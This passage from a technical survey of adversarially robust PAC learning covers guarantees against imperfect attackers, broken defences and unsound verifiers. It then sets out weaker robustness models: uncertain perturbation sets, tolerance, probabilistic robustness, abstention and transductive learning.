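A classifier whose error against A exceeds ε survives k attacks on fresh examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is at most e^(−εk). With k as above, this is δ/(L + 1). The online learner produces at most L + 1 classifiers, so the probability that any of them survives with an error above ε is at most δ. The numbers of examples and queries are both of order

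L·log(L/δ)/ε.

For L = 20 and ε = δ = 0.01, a classifier must survive 765 attacks, and the algorithm needs at most 16,065 examples.

This guarantee applies to the error against A, not to the robust risk. In the example with narrow bands, no attack at the ends of the intervals would fool the flawed classifier, so the algorithm could return it. A stronger attack could then succeed on every example.

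The attack procedure A must also stay the same after release. It may examine the classifier and make random choices, but it may not learn from earlier attempts. If attackers improve their method once they can study the released classifier, the tests during training no longer represent the attacks the classifier will face.

The result is also limited to the realizable setting, and its proof needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. The theorem assumes only that H contains classifiers with zero or arbitrarily small error against A, while the proof assumes that the lowest robust risk in H is zero. The difference matters because A's choice of input depends on the classifier it attacks. A classifier h* may withstand A's attacks on h* but mislabel an input z that A finds when attacking another classifier. Once the learner sees z with its correct label, it rules out h*, and the mistake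 bound no longer applies.

### Why the perfect-oracle proofs fail

The proof for CycleRobust treats the examples that were not used to choose the classifier as a fresh test of its robust risk. When the attacker is imperfect, these examples test only the classifier's error against that attacker.

An attacker that makes random choices creates another problem for the proof, which assumes that deleting an example on which no attack succeeded leaves the result of the run unchanged. But an attack that failed on an example in one run may succeed in the next, so the classifier can depend on those random choices as well as on the examples that caused updates.

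The learners with sample sizes based on d and d* depend even more heavily on certificates. RLUA uses them to decide when its list of alterations is complete, so one missed alteration can leave a whole group out of the boosting step. Both RLUA and bagging return a majority vote. With a perfect oracle, each voter is right on all of U(x) for the examples it was trained on. An imperfect attacker can't guarantee this, because it may have missed a voter's errors. Suppose three voters are all wrong at the same z, but their scores are flat and A misses z each time. If A also attacks the vote by a route that finds z, the vote fails even though A found no error in any of the three voters.

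The 2021 paper left open whether any learner can achieve low error against an imperfect attacker with a sample size that depends only on the VC dimension. It also left open the agnostic setting, attackers that change over time, and guarantees against a whole family of attacks, such as all those that use gradients.

### Broken defences and current evaluation

Many early defences did well against the attacks their designers tried but failed against different ones. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a number of published defences had only made the gradients less useful to an attacker. The fooling inputs still existed, and attacks that worked around the gradients found them. Montasser and colleagues accept that their longest-survivor guarantee doesn't ensure robustness to other attacks either. They argue that it still helps, because the algorithm can turn any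 new attack into a defence without being redesigned.

Researchers now usually test image classifiers with a standard collection of attacks, such as AutoAttack, rather than with one attack of their own. This makes results easier to compare, but it gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy on the test images. A verifier can give a lower bound when the network is small enough.

Verifiers make mistakes too. Zhou and colleagues used the errors they had hidden to find bugs in three leading verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT), which had certified networks that were not robust. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples.

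Some wrong certificates are hard to detect. In 2023, Marabou reported certifying every problem in the vision-transformer set, and the result later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, another tool, ACT, reported certifying all 200 problems in that set, 77 more than the winner. No tool found a counterexample, but this is weak evidence that ACT was right, because the set contains few or no problems with counterexamples that are easy to find.

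Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones, so an input very close to the decision boundary may fool the classifier on one machine and not on another. Ladner and colleagues now require counterexamples to lie exactly within the permitted input set, and they put those that depend on tiny differences in the output in a separate category. They eventually want to require verifiers to produce, with each certificate, a proof that other software could check.

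## Weaker guarantees: partly known sets, tolerance, most perturbations, abstention

The guarantees so far require a classifier that answers every input, is right on all of U(x), and does nearly as well as the best classifier in H against the same adversary. The learner also needs either U itself or an attack procedure that has U built in. Researchers have weakened each of these requirements, either to allow simpler learners or to cover cases where the full guarantee is impossible.

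### When the learner knows only a family of perturbation sets

A designer may expect small pixel changes without knowing how large they will be. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) models this uncertainty with a family of perturbation maps. The learner knows the family but not which member the adversary will use, and it must come within ε of the lowest robust risk in H for that member.

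The results depend on whether the family is totally ordered. One map is at least as large as another, relative to H, if for every h in H and every x, it lets the adversary change h's output at x whenever the other map does. A family is totally ordered if, for any two of its maps, one is at least as large as the other. Balls of unknown radius are totally ordered because a larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre.

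For a totally ordered family, a finite VC dimension is enough in the realizable setting. The learner finds the largest map for which some classifier in H has no robust errors on the sample, and outputs that classifier. Such a classifier also exists for the true map, so the largest map is at least as large as the true one. The chosen classifier therefore has no robust errors on the sample under the true map either.

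For example, suppose that inputs are uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 with label − and from 0.7 to 1 with label +. If the highest input labelled − in the sample is 0.29 and the lowest labelled + is 0.72, thresholds can withstand radii up to about 0.215 on the sample, and the learner picks the midpoint, 0.505. This threshold has zero robust risk at every radius up to 0.195. At 0.2, the largest radius that the realizable setting allows here, its robust risk is 0.8%.

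Lechner and colleagues used this rule in place of RERM in the 2019 compression learner, which gave a sample size of order d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε. The leave-one-out proof of Hanneke and Shaeiri uses only two properties of RERM: it returns members of H, and it makes no robust errors on the examples it receives. This rule has both properties for the true map, so binomial bagging with it avoids the exponential factor and needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

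In the agnostic setting, samples alone are not enough if the learner doesn't know the adversary's radius. In an example adapted from Lechner and colleagues, D gives probability 3/4 to 0.4 with label − and 1/4 to 0.6 with label +, and the radius is either 0.05 or 0.15. At radius 0.05, the threshold at 0.5 has zero robust risk, but a classifier that outputs − at 0.55 has a robust risk of at least 1/4, because the adversary can move 0.6 there. At radius 0.15, the adversary can move both inputs to 0.55, so the lowest robust risk is 1/4, and a classifier that outputs + at 0.55 has a robust risk of at least 3/4. The sample doesn't depend on the radius, so whatever classifier the learner returns, its robust risk is at least 1/4 above the minimum for one of the two radii.

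A perfect attack oracle solves this problem. If the learner submits the threshold at 0.5 with (0.4, −), the oracle finds a mistake only if the radius is 0.15. In general, the learner lists the subsets of the sample on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors for some map in the family. It sorts these subsets by the largest map for which this holds and uses the oracle in a binary search to find where the true map falls in that order. It then runs the realizable learner on the largest subset at or above that point.

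The search takes at most m² queries for m examples, and neither number depends on the Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on [0, 1] are therefore learnable with an oracle if the adversary uses balls of unknown radius, although for some other U an oracle is not enough to learn them.

If the attack might use ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ balls of unknown radius, the family is a union of four ordered families. In the realizable setting, the learner can train one classifier for each ordered family and use the oracle to choose among the four. Without an oracle, learning can fail even with two possible perturbation maps. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, 0.2 with label − and 0.8 with label +. The adversary can move one point by up to 0.4 and the other by up to 0.1, but the learner does not know which point can move farther. In each case, some threshold has zero robust risk, but it must label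 0.5 as − in one case and + in the other, so every classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2 in one of them. Lechner and colleagues show that if the two distances can be any numbers, no finite number of oracle queries is enough either.

### Tolerance

Tolerant learning leaves the adversary unchanged but compares the learner with classifiers that face a stronger one. Let V be a second perturbation map, with U(x) inside V(x) for every x, and write R_U and R_V for the robust risks under the two maps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's classifier ĥ must satisfy

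R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf over h in H of R_V(h) + ε.

Usually U(x) is a ball of radius r and V(x) is a ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. The argument for this relaxation is that a designer who chose a radius of 8/255 would usually have accepted 9/255.

How much tolerance weakens the guarantee depends on the distribution. In the uniform threshold example, the lowest robust risk is 0.2 at radius 0.1 and 0.3 at radius 0.15, so a tolerant learner with γ = 0.5 has to reach only 0.3 + ε. Even a tiny tolerance can weaken the guarantee substantially. In the earlier example with opposite labels at 0.4 and 0.601, γ = 0.01 raises the comparison radius from 0.1 to 0.101, and the guarantee then allows a robust risk of 1/2.

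Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced tolerance in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022). Their sample size was linear in d, whereas the best bound without tolerance could be exponential. Their learner still used a complicated compression scheme. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) extended the idea to perturbation sets of any shape by enlarging U(x) to include every point within distance γ of it. It used a simpler learner but needed extra assumptions about H.

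In 2025, *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* removed those assumptions with a two-step learner for the realizable setting:

1. Run RERM on the sample with the larger map V.
2. At test time, label an input z with the majority label that the RERM classifier gives in a ball of radius γr around z.

The proof shows that smoothing leaves only errors that RERM could have detected at finitely many points. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z in U(x), the RERM classifier is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside V(x) and fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^n of it, where n is the number of features. A finite set of points in V(x), of size about d·(1 + 1/γ)^n, is enough to hit every error region of that size. The bound for finite perturbation sets, which grows with the logarithm of their size, then gives a sample size of order

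(d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε,

up to logarithmic factors. The learner never has to construct the finite sets. In the agnostic setting, however, the researchers use a grid over the input space, run RERM on the grid points in each V(x), and label new inputs by their nearest grid point.

The smoothed classifier is usually not in H, although it closely resembles a member of H. Fully proper learning is still impossible, even for a class of VC dimension 1 with balls as perturbation sets. The proof changes the hard blocks from the earlier counterexample so that each classifier's private points form sequences that converge to the inputs on which it fails. Every ball around such an input, however small, contains some of those points. Each classifier therefore has the same robust losses under U and V, and tolerance does not help a proper learner.

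The 2026 bagging results removed tolerance's advantage in sample size. Montasser points out that his realizable bound depends on neither n nor γ. The tolerant bound includes the factor n·log₂(1 + 1/γ), which is about 2,700 for 784 pixels and γ = 0.1. Bagging avoids this factor while still competing with the best classifier under U itself.

Tolerance still allows a simpler learner, which needs one RERM run where bagging needs on the order of d* runs. That run may be intractable, and a grid over hundreds of features has far too many points to use. The saving therefore matters most for classes where RERM is feasible and d* is large.

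### Withstanding most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness changes "every alteration" to "all but a fraction ρ". The designer chooses a probability distribution over each perturbation set, such as the uniform one, and the loss of h on (x, y) becomes

1[ Pr_z(h(z) ≠ y) > ρ ],

where z is a random member of U(x). At ρ = 0, this is the robust loss except that it ignores sets of errors with probability zero. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed it because they considered worst-case training too conservative. In their view, a few rare alterations account for much of its cost in accuracy and data.

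They proved that for every ρ₀ between 0 and 1/2 there is a hypothesis class for which

- robust learning needs on the order of log₂(1/ρ₀) examples, and
- probabilistically robust learning needs only a constant number, for every ρ from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀.

The classes on which RERM fails suggest where the logarithm comes from. A robust loss class that shatters m inputs can require 2^(m−1) private regions in each perturbation set. If the regions are equal in size, each fills at most a fraction 2^(−(m−1)) of the set. A learner that ignores errors of that size no longer has to distinguish the classifiers, while RERM may need on the order of m examples.

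The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because log₂(1/ρ₀) is only about 20 even when ρ₀ is one in a million. It also applies only to learners that minimise the empirical loss over the class. Ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples for these classes, so their VC dimension is bounded. Bagging therefore also learns them robustly from a constant number of examples.

*On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) shows that some classes of finite VC dimension still have no proper learner when the loss is relaxed. A modification of the hard blocks demonstrates this. Every classifier outputs − on the same fraction ρ of each perturbation set, and the private points are widened into tiny private regions. The shared errors alone are within the allowance, but any private region pushes a classifier over it, so the original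 counting argument still applies. The paper also describes a family of losses between the average and the worst case for which proper learners succeed.

A more serious objection is that an adversary does not choose alterations at random. An attacker who follows the gradient looks for the alterations that the probabilistic loss ignores. In a 784-dimensional ℓ2 ball, 99% of random alterations move a linear classifier's score towards the wrong label by less than about 8% of the distance the worst alteration moves it. This is why probabilistic robustness adds little error in high dimensions. For two normally distributed classes, Robey and colleagues proved that the increase over the best ordinary error rate shrinks with the dimension n like 1/√n for every positive ρ, while the increase for full robustness does not shrink.

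Their own results on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters. The training method minimises the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of random alterations. The table compares it with ordinary training and with adversarial training that uses PGD, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images that withstand at least 99% of random alterations | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
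| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Probabilistic | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The probabilistic method keeps almost all of the ordinary accuracy and does best against random alterations, but PGD attacks succeed on nearly every image. It therefore suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, but offers almost no protection against someone who searches for errors.

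### Refusing to answer

A classifier that may abstain can avoid errors on inputs it has no basis for labelling. Lechner and colleagues count abstaining as an error on an unaltered input but not on an altered one. In the realizable setting, their learner outputs a label only if every classifier in H that fits the sample agrees on it. One of those classifiers has zero robust risk, so any label the learner outputs on an altered input is almost surely right. The learner does not need to know U or query an oracle.

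In the example with two stretches of inputs, this learner refuses every input between 0.29 and 0.72. An adversary who moves an input from 0.25 to 0.4 gets a refusal instead of an error. The refused range contains 5% of unaltered inputs.

The learner works for classes with a finite disagreement coefficient θ. This means that classifiers that each differ from the best one with probability at most r all agree outside a region of probability at most θr. For thresholds, θ is at most 2. The sample size is of order θ²·(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

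For intervals, θ can be infinite. If the true label is − everywhere, a tiny interval around any unseen point also fits the sample, so the learner refuses every input it has not seen. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) overcomes this by showing the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers. There is no perturbation map, and an adversary who knows the learner may choose any test inputs. If the true labelling belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, the learner makes few errors on the batch and seldom refuses inputs that come from D. The learner is efficient whenever ERM is.

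Intervals illustrate why seeing the batch helps. Suppose the learner has 1,000 training inputs, all with label −, and 1,000 test inputs. The true interval contains no training input, so it lies inside one gap between neighbouring training inputs or beyond the outermost ones. The learner refuses all test inputs in any gap that contains more than 20 of them, and outputs − on the rest. It then makes at most 20 errors on any batch the adversary chooses. If the test inputs come from D, the probability that it refuses any of them is below 0.1%, because a refusal would require 21 test inputs in a row with no training input among them.

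The guarantee limits refusals only on inputs from D. An adversary who puts the whole batch into one gap causes no errors, but the learner refuses every input. This may be acceptable if a person can handle the refused inputs, but it gives the adversary a way to shut the system down. Montasser lists later work on this model, now called PQ learning, including versions where the adversary inserts inputs into a stream.

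### Labelling a whole batch without refusals

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, also give the learner all the test inputs at once, but require it to label every one. In return, they restrict the adversary to a perturbation map U. The distribution D generates m training examples and m test examples, the adversary replaces each test input x with some z in U(x), and the learner labels the altered batch. This is transductive learning, in which the learner labels particular inputs and need not produce a classifier for other inputs.

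In the realizable version, the learner picks any classifier in H that

- gives the correct label to every input that the adversary could have turned into a training input, and
- gives each altered test input z the same label as every input that the adversary could have turned into z.

The learner never sees the original test inputs, but each one is among those that the adversary could have turned into z. The chosen classifier therefore makes the same errors on the altered batch as on the originals, and classical theory bounds those. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most about (2m)^d ways to label all 2m originals. Any one labelling with more than εm errors has all of them in the test half with probability at most 2^(−εm). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the batch is thus at most

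(d·log₂(2m) + log₂(1/δ))/m.

For d = 1, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 1.8%. The guarantee holds even if the adversary alters the training inputs too, as long as their labels are correct.

However, some classifier must meet both conditions, which requires a classifier that withstands a stronger adversary. That adversary can replace x with any x′ whose perturbation set overlaps U(x). For balls, this doubles the radius, a tolerance of γ = 1. For example, if the points 0.4 (labeled −) and 0.6 (labeled +) are equally likely and the radius is 0.09, the threshold at 0.5 has zero robust risk. At radius 0.18, every classifier fails on at least one of the two points. The agnostic bound is twice the lowest robust risk at the doubled radius, plus a term of order √(d/m). In this example the bound is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing.

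The learner is proper, but this does not contradict the theorem about proper learners because its classifier has to work only on this batch. The method also does not convert into an ordinary robust learner. One could try to label a single altered input by filling the rest of the batch with unaltered training inputs, but the adversary would then have to fool the learner on only one known input, whereas in the transductive problem it must cause errors on many inputs at once.

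Montasser and colleagues asked whether a transductive learner could compete with the best classifier at the original radius. Bagging now provides such a learner when the training data are clean, because a classifier with low robust risk can label the test batch. The transductive learner still has the advantages of being proper and tolerating altered training inputs. Practical defences that use test batches have a weaker record. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2020 defence for neural networks that a new attack broke in 2021.

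The table lists what each model assumes and promises when its assumptions hold.

| Model | Main assumptions | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partly known sets | U belongs to a known, totally ordered family; the agnostic setting also needs a perfect attack oracle | Robust risk within ε of the best in H under the true U |
| Tolerance | The learner knows U and a larger map V | Robust risk under U within ε of the best in H under V |
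| Probabilistic robustness | Alterations are random, with a known distribution | Few examples on which more than a fraction ρ of alterations cause errors |
| Abstention with a test batch | The true labelling belongs to a class of finite VC dimension; test inputs are arbitrary | Few errors on the batch and few refusals on inputs from D |
| Transductive robustness | Some classifier in H withstands an adversary with twice the radius | Few errors on the altered batch, with no refusals |
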